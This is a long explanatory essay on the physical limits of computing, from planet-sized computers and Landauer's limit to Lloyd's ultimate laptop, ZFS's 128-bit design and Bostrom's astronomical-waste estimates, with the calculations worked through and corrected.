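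A solid computer can't grow much beyond a radius of about 10,000 kilometres either, because at that size the pressure at the centre of a diamond-like body becomes comparable to the energy that holds its atoms together, and the material fails. Sending messages between the computer's parts also takes power. A one-watt transmitter using light can send at most about 2 × 10^17 bits per second, and this limit grows only with the square root of the power.

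Size also determines whether a computer can act as one machine. The lecture notes divide the computer's width by the distance a signal travels in one processing step. The ratio is 1 for a human brain, which is about 10 centimetres wide, with signals that travel at up to 100 metres per second and steps of about a millisecond. It is 60 million for a computer 18,000 kilometres wide with light signals and nanosecond steps. Each processor would take 60 million steps while a message crossed the machine, so most of the work would have to stay local, as it does on the internet.

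### Zeus, a planet made mostly of cables

Sandberg's best-known worked example, Zeus, is a nearly solid diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, just below the limit for that material. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) gives its mass as 1.8 times the Earth's, which fits a ball of diamond that size. Its circuits are mostly reversible and compute with quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons. It stores data in molecules. A separate shell around the sphere blocks radiation and carries the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shell supply power.

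All the processors and memory sit in an outer layer 1.35 kilometres thick. Optical links between them fill the rest of the sphere, which is more than 99.9% of its volume. Sandberg called this the cortex model, after the thin, folded outer layer of the human brain.

The links need so much room because both their number and their length grow with the computer. Doubling the computer's width makes room for eight times as many processors. If each processor keeps the same number of long links, and those links double in length, the wiring needs sixteen times the volume. Sandberg had already limited the wiring by assuming a "small-world" network, in which only 1% of the links cover long distances and messages reach distant processors through a few intermediate ones.

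The outer layer holds about 0.045% of Zeus's volume. Multiplying the volume of the whole sphere by the computing power of a cubic centimetre of processors would therefore overestimate Zeus's computing power by a factor of more than two thousand. The post of May 1999 applied this method to a tenth of its Jupiter brain's volume. At 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, Zeus's outer layer could still store up to 1.4 × 10^45 bits if it contained nothing but memory.

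Members of the mailing list compared Zeus with Bradbury's design in August 1999. *Re: Bioastronomy* suggested that a structure like Zeus might be better for a civilization that cared more about communication than about computation or memory, but that such machines would probably be small because of shortages of material. Bradbury's shells collect as much power as possible but have long delays, while a compact sphere has shorter delays but much less power.

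### How efficient a Jupiter brain can be

Sandberg returned to the subject in a later note, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, which concentrates on delays and heat. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a large one needs to produce very little heat per cubic metre. If it cools only by radiating from its surface, its greatest possible radius is

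R = 3σT⁴/P,

where T is the surface temperature, P is the heat produced per cubic metre and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 in standard units. Sandberg set T at 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts. A sphere that produced as much heat as a current processor, about 100 watts per cubic centimetre, could then have a radius of only 29 centimetres. At the heat density of a human brain the limit is 2 kilometres, and for quantum dots at full speed it is 470 metres. A computer as large as Zeus could produce only about 3 watts per cubic metre, more than four thousand times less than a brain.

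Reversible computing offers a way around this, because it wastes less energy when it runs more slowly. In Sandberg's model, running the quantum dots at 3% of full speed cuts their heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. Each part is thirty times slower, but the larger sphere has a billion times the volume, so it performs about 30 million times as many operations per second. Making a computer larger and slower is therefore worthwhile if only total computing power matters.

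Pumping coolant through the interior also helps, but the pipes take up space. By Sandberg's formula, computing could fill less than 1% of a sphere one kilometre in radius running at full speed, and pipes would fill the rest. At 3% of full speed, the computing share rises to 86%. The note leaves out the wiring, which Sandberg called the key issue and which had filled nearly all of Zeus.

He concluded that "building a Jupiter-sized computer is tough" and that computers the size of asteroids would be far easier. He expected any planet-sized computer to be either reversible or mostly passive storage. He was describing what such a machine would be like if someone built one, which gives no reason to think anyone will.

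### Dividing the Sun's output by Landauer's limit

Bradbury's figure depends on Drexler's design, but Landauer's limit can give a ceiling for any computer that erases bits using the Sun's energy. At 300 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so

(3.8 × 10^26) ÷ (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second.

At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background, each erasure takes about 110 times less energy, so the result is about 1.5 × 10^49. Wright's more careful calculation, which includes the entropy carried by radiation, raises both figures by up to a third but doesn't change their order of magnitude.

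The colder figure is much harder to approach. According to a comment on *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a forum post that calculates this figure, a sphere radiating the Sun's output at 4 kelvin would have a radius of about 15% of a light-year. Bradbury's 10^26 kilograms spread over a sphere that large would weigh about 4 milligrams per square metre, roughly a ten-thousandth as much as kitchen foil. At exactly the background temperature, the sphere would absorb as much radiation from space as it emitted, so it could not get rid of any heat. Ever larger spheres would therefore approach the figure of 1.5 × 10^49 without reaching it.

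Wright's earlier review, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), notes that large spheres extract more useful energy from starlight and need less of it for each operation. But if the mass grows with the surface area, doubling the mass increases the rate of computation by only about 20%. Wright therefore expects the best use of material to be a fairly small, hot sphere.

### Why the figures differ by thirteen orders of magnitude

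Physics students at the University of Leicester made the same kind of calculation assuming existing technology. In *Matrioshka Brain*, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) assumed eleven shells of silicon solar panels with an efficiency of 26.3%, which together would convert about half of the Sun's output into electricity. With computers as energy-efficient as the Sunway TaihuLight, the most powerful supercomputer of the time, they got about 10^36 floating-point operations per second.

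| Calculation | Power used (watts) | Operations per joule | Operations per second | What counts as an operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddison and colleagues, 2017 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^36 | floating-point operation |
| Bradbury's figure, with Drexler's efficiency | 10^26 | 10^16 | 10^42 | instruction |
| Landauer's limit at 300 K | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^47 | bit erasure |
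| Landauer's limit at 2.7 K | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^49 | bit erasure |

The assumed power varies by less than a factor of four, so nearly all of the spread comes from the number of operations per joule. The first six orders of magnitude are the difference between a supercomputer that existed in 2017 and a mechanical computer that has been designed but not built. The students' estimate is proportional to the operations per joule of the chip they chose, so it reflects one year's hardware rather than a limit on the computing a star could power.

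The next five orders of magnitude come mostly from counting bit erasures instead of instructions. One of Drexler's instructions uses about 35,000 times the Landauer minimum at 300 kelvin, but it also involves many logical steps. A floating-point operation on a current chip takes roughly 15,000 switches. If each switch erased one bit at the minimum energy, 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second would equal about 9 × 10^42 floating-point operations per second, within a factor of ten of Bradbury's figure. The last two orders of magnitude come from the drop in temperature from 300 to 2.7 kelvin.

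The students' estimate also shows how much a design can leave out and still produce a figure for computing power. Their eleven iron shells, each a metre thick, would weigh 1.2 × 10^28 kilograms, more than a hundred times the mass that Bradbury allowed and, by the students' calculation, more than all the iron in the solar system outside the Sun. They concluded that building the shells would be almost impossible and suggested a thinner swarm or a ring instead.

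On Wikipedia's talk page *Talk:Matrioshka brain*, one contributor multiplied 5 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram, the figure Lloyd derived for his ultimate laptop, by 450 Earth masses and offered the result, 1.35 × 10^78 operations per second, as a "hand-wavy upper limit". This is 36 orders of magnitude above Bradbury's figure but does not contradict it, because Lloyd's figure treats the computer's entire mass as energy available for computing, while Bradbury's machine runs on sunlight and uses its mass as building material.

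### A limit relabelled as a lower bound

The forum post on the solar system originally presented 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second as the most that anyone could compute with the Sun's energy. Readers objected that reversible computers can do more, and the author added a note that the figure was too low and "now just a lower bound".

The objection is correct, but a figure that isn't a ceiling isn't necessarily a lower bound. A lower bound would require a reason to think some machine could do at least this much, and the calculation assumes perfect efficiency and a sphere at exactly the background temperature, which no finite sphere can reach while disposing of the Sun's heat. The figure is best described as a ceiling on bit erasures for a computer that runs on sunlight and radiates its heat into space.

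The post concludes that the limit of computation is far above all humans combined, which would hold even if the limit were far below 10^49. It estimates that all living humans together perform about 10^27 synaptic updates per second, assuming 2.5 × 10^14 synapses per person and 500 updates per second at each. The assumed rate is generous, because Carlsmith's range for the average synapse is 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Even the Leicester students' 10^36 is a billion times the human total, or ten million times if each update takes a hundred floating-point operations. The author also infers a limit on intelligence from the limit on computation, but that inference needs an argument that the calculation does not provide.

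### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilization might get more computation from the same energy by waiting. Sandberg developed this idea with Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković in a 2017 paper on the "aestivation hypothesis", named after the summer equivalent of hibernation. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and over roughly a trillion years its temperature will approach a floor of about 10^-30 kelvin. Each joule would then be enough for about 10^30 times as many bit erasures as today. Sandberg and his coauthors suggested that this might explain why astronomers see no alien civilizations, since the aliens may have gathered their resources and gone dormant.

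Charles Bennett, whose 1973 paper showed how to compute reversibly, published a correction in 2019 with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They pointed out that the argument assumes a computer can dispose of its entropy only by sending it into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of systems that have not reached maximum entropy, and a computer can use those instead.

A memory full of zeros is a simple example of an ordered system that can absorb entropy. The computer can swap an unwanted bit for one of the zeros without producing any heat, and the swap uses up one bit of the memory's order. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel showed that other ordered systems can absorb entropy at the same rate, one bit of order for each bit erased. This rate doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so a civilization gains nothing by waiting to use these systems.

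The correction undermines the explanation for the missing aliens but doesn't reduce the possible amount of computing. A commenter on the forum post took the correction to mean that a civilization could get the same gain without waiting. If so, Landauer's limit at today's background temperature does not cap what a civilization could compute with its resources. The commenter also described the aestivation paper's scheme as exploratory engineering, which sketches one way of doing something to show that at least that much is possible, without predicting that anyone will do it.

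## Lloyd's ultimate laptop, 2000

In a paper published in *Nature* in August 2000, Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated the most that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do. He called this imagined computer the "ultimate laptop". Bradbury and Sandberg had to work out how a giant computer would get its power and lose its heat, but Lloyd used a few constants of physics to find limits that would apply whatever the computer's design. He calculated that the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 2 × 10^31 bits.

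### From energy to speed

To turn a 0 into a 1, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least

t = πħ/2E

to do this. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the energy above the lowest level the system can have. An older limit, the correct form of the uncertainty relation that Bremermann misread, has the same formula but uses the spread of the energy instead of its average.

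*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. A quantum state combines several energy levels, and the contribution of each level oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. Let pₙ be the probability of finding the system at energy Eₙ. After a time t, two sums measure how much the system still resembles its starting state:

- C = Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ)
- D = Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ)

The system has become fully distinguishable from its starting state only when both sums are zero. For every x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting Eₙt/ħ for x, multiplying by pₙ and adding up the levels gives

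C ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ + D).

Setting C and D to zero leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t must be at least πħ/2E.

Some systems change this fast. A quantum bit split equally between two energy levels flips in the minimum time. Lloyd pointed out that the small quantum computers of 2000 already worked at this limit, if E includes only the energy of the interaction that flips the bit. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009) proved that systems can come arbitrarily close to the limit that combines average energy and spread. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the Margolus–Levitin limit exactly. A quantum bit with any randomness in its state falls slightly short of that limit.

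If each operation takes at least πħ/2E, a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd took E to be the whole mass-energy of the computer, mc², which is 8.99 × 10^16 joules for one kilogram:

(2 × 8.99 × 10^16) ÷ (3.142 × 1.055 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd's figure is exactly four times what Bremermann's formula gives for a kilogram, because Lloyd divided the energy by πħ/2, a quarter of Planck's constant, and Bremermann divided it by the whole constant. Lloyd's main contribution was to support the limit with a theorem and to count logical operations instead of bits moved.

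Building the computer from more gates doesn't raise its maximum number of operations per second. If a designer divides the energy E equally among N gates, each gate can switch at most 2E/πħN times per second, so the total is still at most 2E/πħ. The designer can choose between a few fast gates, which suit a calculation where each step depends on the last, and many slow ones, which suit work that divides into independent parts.

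### From entropy to memory

A system that could be in any of W states can store log₂ W bits, and its maximum entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing the maximum entropy by k ln 2 therefore gives the number of bits. To estimate it, Lloyd treated the computer's whole mass as radiation in a one-litre box. Radiation at temperature T in a volume V has energy

E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³).

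With 9 × 10^16 joules in one litre, the temperature is 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy, 4E/3T, is 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, enough for 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

Lloyd called this figure a lower bound on the maximum memory because it includes only photons. Neutrinos, electrons and positrons would add some entropy, but the correction is small, since ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would increase the memory only tenfold. The same kilogram could also store more in a larger box, where it would be cooler.

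When the laptop uses all its memory, each bit flips about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre box, and in that time each bit flips about eight billion times. The computer in the *Matrioshka Brains* lecture notes is 18,000 kilometres wide, but its processors take only 60 million steps while a message crosses it, so by this measure the ultimate laptop would be harder to run as a single machine.

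### What running it would require

To reach these figures, the laptop would have to turn all of its matter into energy. Lloyd's comparison of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion understates this, because fusing hydrogen into helium releases less than 1% of the mass-energy. Releasing all of it from ordinary matter would require protons and neutrons to disappear, which nobody has observed. Lloyd mentioned the option of requiring their number to stay the same, but set it aside because a black hole could form and evaporate without preserving it. He also assumed complete control over every particle, which he said nobody could achieve in practice.

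Errors are a further difficulty. The machine has to get rid of the information about each error, and Lloyd supposed that it would do so by radiating from its surface at the temperature of its memory. A one-litre cube has six faces with a total area of 0.06 square metres. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power it radiates at 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin is

5.67 × 10^-8 × (5.87 × 10^8)⁴ × 0.06 ≈ 4 × 10^26 watts.

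The laptop would radiate slightly more power than the Sun. (Lloyd's paper gives the surface area as a hundredth of a square metre, but his wattage is right for all six faces.) Without an equal inflow of energy, it would radiate away the equivalent of its own mass in about a fifth of a nanosecond, after completing roughly 10^41 operations.

Even this flow of heat can carry away only about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so the laptop could make at most about one error in every 10^10 operations. Lloyd allowed one bit of information for each error. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) gives a formula that also includes the information about which operation went wrong, which lowers the tolerable rate to about three errors in 10^12 operations. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the laws of physics allow.

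Lloyd also estimated how much a kilogram of matter could compute if its atoms stayed intact. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, each of which could store one bit. The electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in total. This is about ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop, but it is still not a design for a working computer. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so nearly all the operations would have to be reversible. Input and output would also be slow. He calculated that a computer with 10^23 bits and a connection of 10^12 bits per second would need about 10,000 years to read and rewrite its memory once.

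Lloyd thought memory might come closer to its limit than speed would. Over the previous fifty years, engineers had gone from storing about one bit per square centimetre to one per square micrometre, and he found it "not inconceivable" that the next fifty would bring a similar improvement, which would mean storing roughly one bit per atom. This is the closest he came to a forecast of his own, and he gave it no probability.

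Current chips run far below the speed limit because nearly all their energy remains in their mass, where it isn't used for computing, and because they use a great many electrons to represent each bit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation. The Margolus–Levitin theorem would allow a gate with only that much energy to switch 6 × 10^17 times per second, over 300 million times the clock rate of an NVIDIA H100.

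In the paper's most extreme case, the kilogram shrinks into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. The speed limit stays at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second because the energy is the same, but the memory falls to 3.8 × 10^16 bits. A signal now takes about as long to travel around the hole as a bit takes to flip, so the machine could perform its steps one after another. The hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Lloyd said that only a theory of quantum gravity could settle whether such a computer is possible even in principle. Reilly and Lloyd have since argued that exactly half of a black hole's energy is available for computing.

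Before presenting these calculations, Lloyd warned that even very clever engineers might never reach the limits.

### Whether energy alone limits speed

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can change to a state fully distinguishable from its previous one. It limits computing speed only if every operation requires such a change. Ordinary computers seem to meet this condition, but in 2017 Jordan described quantum computers that do not.

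Jordan's machine has a set of working bits and a clock that records how far the program has run. Unlike an ordinary clock, it is in a quantum superposition of many steps, like a wave spread over a stretch as long as the program. The wave moves along the sequence of steps, and by the time it has passed through a program of G gates, the machine has performed all of them. Yet the machine has gone through only about three fully distinguishable states, one before the program, one during it and one after.

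The wave is so wide that it would normally begin with part of the work already done and end with part of it unfinished. Jordan prevented this by adding idle steps at both ends of the program. In his example, each idle stretch is twice as long as the program, and a measurement at the end gives the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

The gates still act in order, even though the time at which any single gate acts is very uncertain, because the uncertainties are all linked. The machine performs more gates for each distinguishable state when the program is longer, so the ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to G, with no upper limit.

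This disproves the general claim that energy alone limits the speed of computing, but it doesn't show how to build an unlimited computer. If the forces between the bits have a fixed strength, a longer program lets the machine use less energy but doesn't make it faster. Raising this design's speed at constant energy requires stronger forces, and Jordan left open whether another design could avoid that. Nobody had shown that such a machine could correct its errors. Jordan thought it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited computing speed.

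He suggested that limits on how densely bits can be packed, and on how fast signals travel, could restore a ceiling. A gate that acts on two neighbouring bits can't work faster than a signal can pass between them. Applying this to the ultimate laptop gives a useful check on Lloyd's number. If 2.1 × 10^31 bits fill a litre evenly, neighbours are 3.6 × 10^-12 metres apart, and light covers that distance in 1.2 × 10^-20 seconds. With all the bits working in pairs, the total is

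(1.07 × 10^31 pairs) ÷ (1.2 × 10^-20 seconds) ≈ 9 × 10^50 operations per second.

This is less than twice Lloyd's figure. The two figures are close because the temperature of hot radiation determines both how closely bits can be packed and how quickly they can flip. The agreement isn't a proof, because a gate that acts on a single bit needs no signal from a neighbour and the memory figure is an estimate.

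The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* accepts Jordan's conclusion that realistic bounds need assumptions about information density and signal speed. Reilly and Lloyd still treat 2E/πħ as the limit on operations per second. Their bound holds for machines in which each operation produces a distinguishable state, which includes every conventional computer. For computers in general, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is a limit only under further assumptions, though plausible ones give about the same number.

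### The universe as a computer

Lloyd later applied the same formula to everything in the visible universe. In Edge's *The Computational Universe*, a talk published by an online magazine, he started from a density of about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre and an age of 13 billion years. A sphere 13 billion light-years in radius at that density has a mass-energy of about 1.2 × 10^69 joules. Each joule allows 6 × 10^33 operations per second, and the universe has existed for 4.1 × 10^17 seconds:

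1.2 × 10^69 × 6 × 10^33 × 4.1 × 10^17 ≈ 3 × 10^120 operations.

Lloyd gave the total as about 10^120 and said it might be a hundred times larger. He put the memory at 10^90 bits if only matter stores information, and at 10^120 bits if gravity can store it too, though the larger figure depends on speculative theories.

This total is an upper limit on the number of operations that could have happened since the Big Bang. An "operation" here is any change of a physical system into a distinguishable state, including the collisions of atoms in a gas cloud. Almost none of this activity would be useful for calculation. Like Bremermann's figure, the total is useful for ruling out calculations. A calculation that needs 10^150 steps, each producing a distinguishable state, could not have taken place anywhere in the visible universe.

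### Two hundred and fifty years

In the paper's last sentence, Lloyd wrote that if Moore's law continued, which he said seemed "highly unlikely", computers would need only 250 years to make up the 40 orders of magnitude between a laptop of 2000 and the ultimate laptop.

Forty orders of magnitude is about 133 doublings. The *Nature* paper gives the doubling time as 18 months, while Lloyd's preprint gives it as two years.

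| Starting from 2000 | Doublings | At 18 months each | At 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of ordinary matter, 10^40 operations per second | 100 | 149 years | 199 years |
| Ultimate laptop, 40 orders of magnitude | 133 | 199 years | 266 years |
| Memory of the ultimate laptop, from 10^10 to 10^31 bits | 70 | 105 years | 140 years |

The figure of 250 years fits the preprint's doubling time much better than the published paper's. Somebody probably changed the doubling time before publication without recalculating the result. The date also depends on how one counts operations. Lloyd credited a laptop in 2000 with 10^10 operations per second, but Science News' *Going to digital extremes* credited that year's best chips with 10^13. Starting from the higher number would remove ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years.

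The sentence is a conditional statement, not a forecast. Lloyd considered its condition very unlikely, and he had called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". The first row of the table gives another reason to doubt that the trend would continue. By about 2150 or 2200, a computer following it would have reached the limit for matter with intact atoms. For the next 50 to 70 years, every doubling would have to come from converting more of the machine into something like the interior of an explosion. Engineers sustained the trend by shrinking transistors, so it is not evidence about whether doublings could continue in this way.

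Lloyd was less careful about using a physical limit to predict timing. He opens the *Nature* paper by asking when Moore's law will break down, and promises that applying the laws of physics to computation will answer this. In the interview *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, Lloyd (2001) described how powerful computers can be and where Moore's law must stop as "exactly the same" question. They are the same only if nothing stops the trend before it reaches the physical limit. Cost, heat or a lack of demand could stop it dozens of orders of magnitude short of the limit, and the limit can't be used to predict whether they will.

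### What the press made of it

The reports from 2000 included Lloyd's conditions. The science journalist George Johnson (2000) told readers not to expect such a machine from Apple or IBM, and wrote that the subject was "not about what is probable but what is possible". But he also wrote that the work gave engineers "an ideal to aim for", which treats the limit as a target. Science News quoted the warning that nobody can guarantee reaching the limits, called the fastest design particularly impractical, and noted that it would burn up its own mass on its "first and only run". Neither article mentioned the 250-year figure.

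The early coverage did not turn the ultimate laptop into a prediction. The number reached the Extropians mailing list, where members had discussed Jupiter brains the year before. Four days after the paper appeared, Clark (2000) posted its last three sentences there without comment, and those sentences included the words "highly unlikely". On Edge, the introduction to Lloyd's interview called his conclusion "stunning" but also quoted his view that packaging problems alone made the memory limit unlikely to be reached. Lloyd joked that people kept phoning to order the laptop, that the factory did not exist yet, and that switching one on might destroy Boston.

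### Choosing a size for file systems

Some engineers soon found a practical use for the limit. In 2004, Sun Microsystems was preparing ZFS, a file system, which is software that tracks where data is stored on disks. ZFS used 128-bit addresses, while most file systems of the time used 64-bit ones. After a reader suggested that 64 bits would have been plenty, Jeff Bonwick (2004) argued in *128-bit storage* that 64 bits were too few and, separately, that 128 were enough.

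He argued against 64 bits by forecasting the growth of storage. Some customers already had 2^50 bytes of data, only 14 doublings short of 2^64. If storage kept doubling every 9 to 12 months, they would reach 2^64 bytes in roughly a decade. Readers replied that file systems number blocks of data, not single bytes. With 512-byte blocks, 64-bit addresses would last for another nine doublings.

Bonwick used Lloyd's limit to show that 128 bits were enough. A full system would hold 2^128 blocks of 512 bytes, or 2^140 bits. At 10^31 bits per kilogram, the storage would weigh about 140 billion kilograms. Since Lloyd's memory consists of pure energy, Bonwick multiplied this mass by c² and got 1.2 × 10^28 joules. Boiling the oceans would take 3.4 × 10^27 joules, so filling the system would "literally, require more energy than boiling the oceans".

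That last claim is wrong because Lloyd's figure is the maximum number of bits that one kilogram of matter in one litre can hold, not the minimum energy needed to store a bit. A larger, cooler memory needs far less energy per bit. One of Bonwick's readers, Peeter Vois, pointed out that storing each bit with one electronvolt, a typical energy for an electron in a circuit, would take 2.2 × 10^23 joules. By Landauer's limit, erasing 2^140 bits once at room temperature takes at least 4 × 10^21 joules, about a millionth of the energy needed to boil the oceans.

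A full system also would not exceed the "quantum limits of earth-based storage", a phrase from an earlier remark by Bonwick quoted in Kelsay (2004), a mailing-list message. Another reader of Bonwick's post calculated that the Earth's crust, at one bit per atom, could hold half a million full systems.

Bonwick's design decision is still sound after these corrections. At one bit per atom, using Lloyd's figure of 10^25 atoms per kilogram, a single full system would weigh about 140 trillion tonnes. The message that quoted Bonwick compared his confidence to the remark, often attributed to Bill Gates, that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. Unlike that remark, which was a guess about what people would want, Bonwick's decision depended only on a limit on what they could build.

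To outgrow ZFS, customers would have to turn a mass equal to a large asteroid into memory with a bit on every atom. Extrapolating Bonwick's own growth rate without considering this limit would put that between about 2069 and 2091, because growing from 2^50 bytes to the full 2^137 takes 87 doublings.

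## Bostrom's count of possible lives, 2003 to 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom needed a lower bound on the computing power an advanced civilization could have, whereas Bonwick had needed an upper bound on storage. In two papers published in 2003, Bostrom used Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations per second. The second paper, "Astronomical Waste", uses that figure to estimate how many potential human lives are lost while the stars go unused. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reached a much larger total of 10^58 lives.

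### Why Bostrom set Lloyd's limit aside

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, or people with experiences like ours are almost certainly simulated. The argument depends on mature civilizations having enough computing power to run a huge number of simulations.

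Bostrom cited Lloyd's figure of 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer but did not use it. He thought nobody could be confident in any upper limit, because physicists lack a complete theory and might find ways around the known limits. He was more confident about lower bounds, which assume only mechanisms that scientists already understand. His examples were Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, which would perform 10^21 instructions per second, and Bradbury's estimate of 10^42.

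Bostrom used Bradbury's design estimate, unreduced, as a lower bound on what a mature civilization could reach. For a margin of error, he relied on later engineers improving on known designs, which he thought were "probably far from optimal". That is reasonable if Drexler's computer would work roughly as calculated. If it would not, some other design might still reach 10^42, but Drexler's calculation would no longer support that.

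Bostrom described Bradbury's machine as a computer with about the mass of a large planet. The mass is right, but he left out the star that powers the machine.

The simulation argument would still work if this figure were enormously wrong. Bostrom estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which a computer performing 10^42 per second would finish in a millionth of a second or less. At the 10^36 per second that the Leicester students calculated for existing technology, the simulation would take at most a second, and at 10^30 it would take at most twelve days. A civilization that lasts for millions of years could run a great many simulations at any of these speeds. Bostrom also wrote that the argument works equally well if technological maturity is hundreds of thousands of years away.

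### Lives lost per century of delay

Stars shine whether or not anybody uses their light. If a civilization starts settling space a century late, and everything afterwards also happens a century late, it loses a century of whatever it could have done at full size. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about a hundred million light-years across that includes the Milky Way:

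10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star ÷ 10^17 operations per second per brain = 10^38 brains.

This is the number of simulated people who could be alive at one time. If each life lasts about a century, it is also the number of lives lost for every century of delay. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10^29.

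In his footnotes, Bostrom cites Bradbury's unpublished manuscript "Matrioshka Brains" for the figure of 10^42 and Drexler's *Nanosystems* for the technology. The two sources are not independent, because 10^42 is what the Sun could power at the efficiency Drexler calculated. Bostrom's figure for the brain is more cautious, since it lies in the upper half of the published range and a smaller one would have produced more lives. Bostrom thought that simulating people's surroundings would not add much to the computation needed.

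Bostrom called the estimate conservative because it assumed only computing mechanisms that someone had at least outlined in the literature. He then made a second estimate for readers who doubted that a computer could contain a person. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay in settling it would lose roughly 3 × 10^13 lives. Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers mattered less than the fact that they are huge, and he used them to argue that avoiding extinction is far more important than settling space quickly.

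### Ćirković's estimate from entropy

Bostrom offered his calculation as a replacement for one by the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, also estimated how many lives humanity would lose by delaying the settlement of the supercluster, but he started from thermodynamics instead of a design for a computer. He took the light of 10^12 Suns over a century and divided its energy by kT ln 2 at 2.73 kelvin, which gives about 5 × 10^70 bits. He assumed that a civilization could use a tenth of the energy for computing, and that each person accounts for 10^23 bits:

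(5 × 10^69 bits) ÷ (10^23 bits per person) = 5 × 10^46 lives per century.

Ćirković considered this figure conservative, even an absolute lower limit. He had left out other sources of energy, such as the formation of black holes, and had ignored the possibility that a civilization that stays at home might die out before it can leave.

Bostrom objected that the estimate assumes a civilization could put all the lost entropy to productive use, although no known technology came anywhere near doing so. He called this assumption "radically unconservative" for a lower bound. Ćirković's full paper assumes that only a tenth could be used, but the objection still applies, because using a tenth would require computers within a factor of ten of Landauer's limit at a temperature close to absolute zero.

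The two authors agreed closely about the resources, but their totals differ by a factor of 500 million because they made different assumptions about computers and people.

| | Ćirković | Bostrom, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight available | 4 × 10^38 watts | about 10^39 watts |
| Computing per century | 5 × 10^69 bits | 3 × 10^64 operations |
| Computing per life | 10^23 bits | 3 × 10^26 operations |
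| Lives per century | 5 × 10^46 | 10^38 |

Bostrom's objection concerns the second row, where Ćirković's figure is about five orders of magnitude higher. The third row accounts for more than three further orders of magnitude. There Ćirković used 10^23 bits for a whole lifetime, which appears to be a mistake. The number comes from a 1979 paper by Freeman Dyson, who calculated it from the heat a human body gives off during one moment of consciousness, lasting about a second. A body that releases 200 joules in a second at 300 kelvin produces enough entropy for 7 × 10^22 bits, which Dyson rounded up.

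A century contains 3.2 × 10^9 such moments, so one life would need about 3 × 10^32 bits. Ćirković's total then falls to about 2 × 10^37 lives per century, which is less than Bostrom's. Ćirković's method gives a modest total even with very efficient computers because it counts, for each simulated person, all the entropy that a living body produces, most of which has nothing to do with thinking.

### What must be true for the estimate to be a floor

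Bostrom's 10^38 is a lower bound on potential only if a civilization could build the computers, settle the stars and create people in software. The claim concerns what is possible, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone would want to do these things.

The computers have to be about as efficient as Drexler's mechanical processor and keep working when a star's entire output runs through them. Drexler had calculated the processor's performance in detail, but Bradbury had not worked out the cooling. The total stays large even if this part of the plan fails. With the Leicester students' figure of 10^36 operations per second for each star, the supercluster could support 10^32 simulated people at a time.

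Capturing a star's light looks easier than building the computers. Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life*, assumed that half of Mercury's mass is usable and calculated that it would make a sphere half a millimetre thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun. He thought that was plenty, because most of the structure would be mirrors that concentrate sunlight on a smaller number of engines or cells. But a civilization would have to repeat the work at roughly 10^13 stars, using probes that can cross millions of light-years and start an industry on arrival, and those stars would have to be unoccupied. The biological and digital estimates depend equally on settling these stars.

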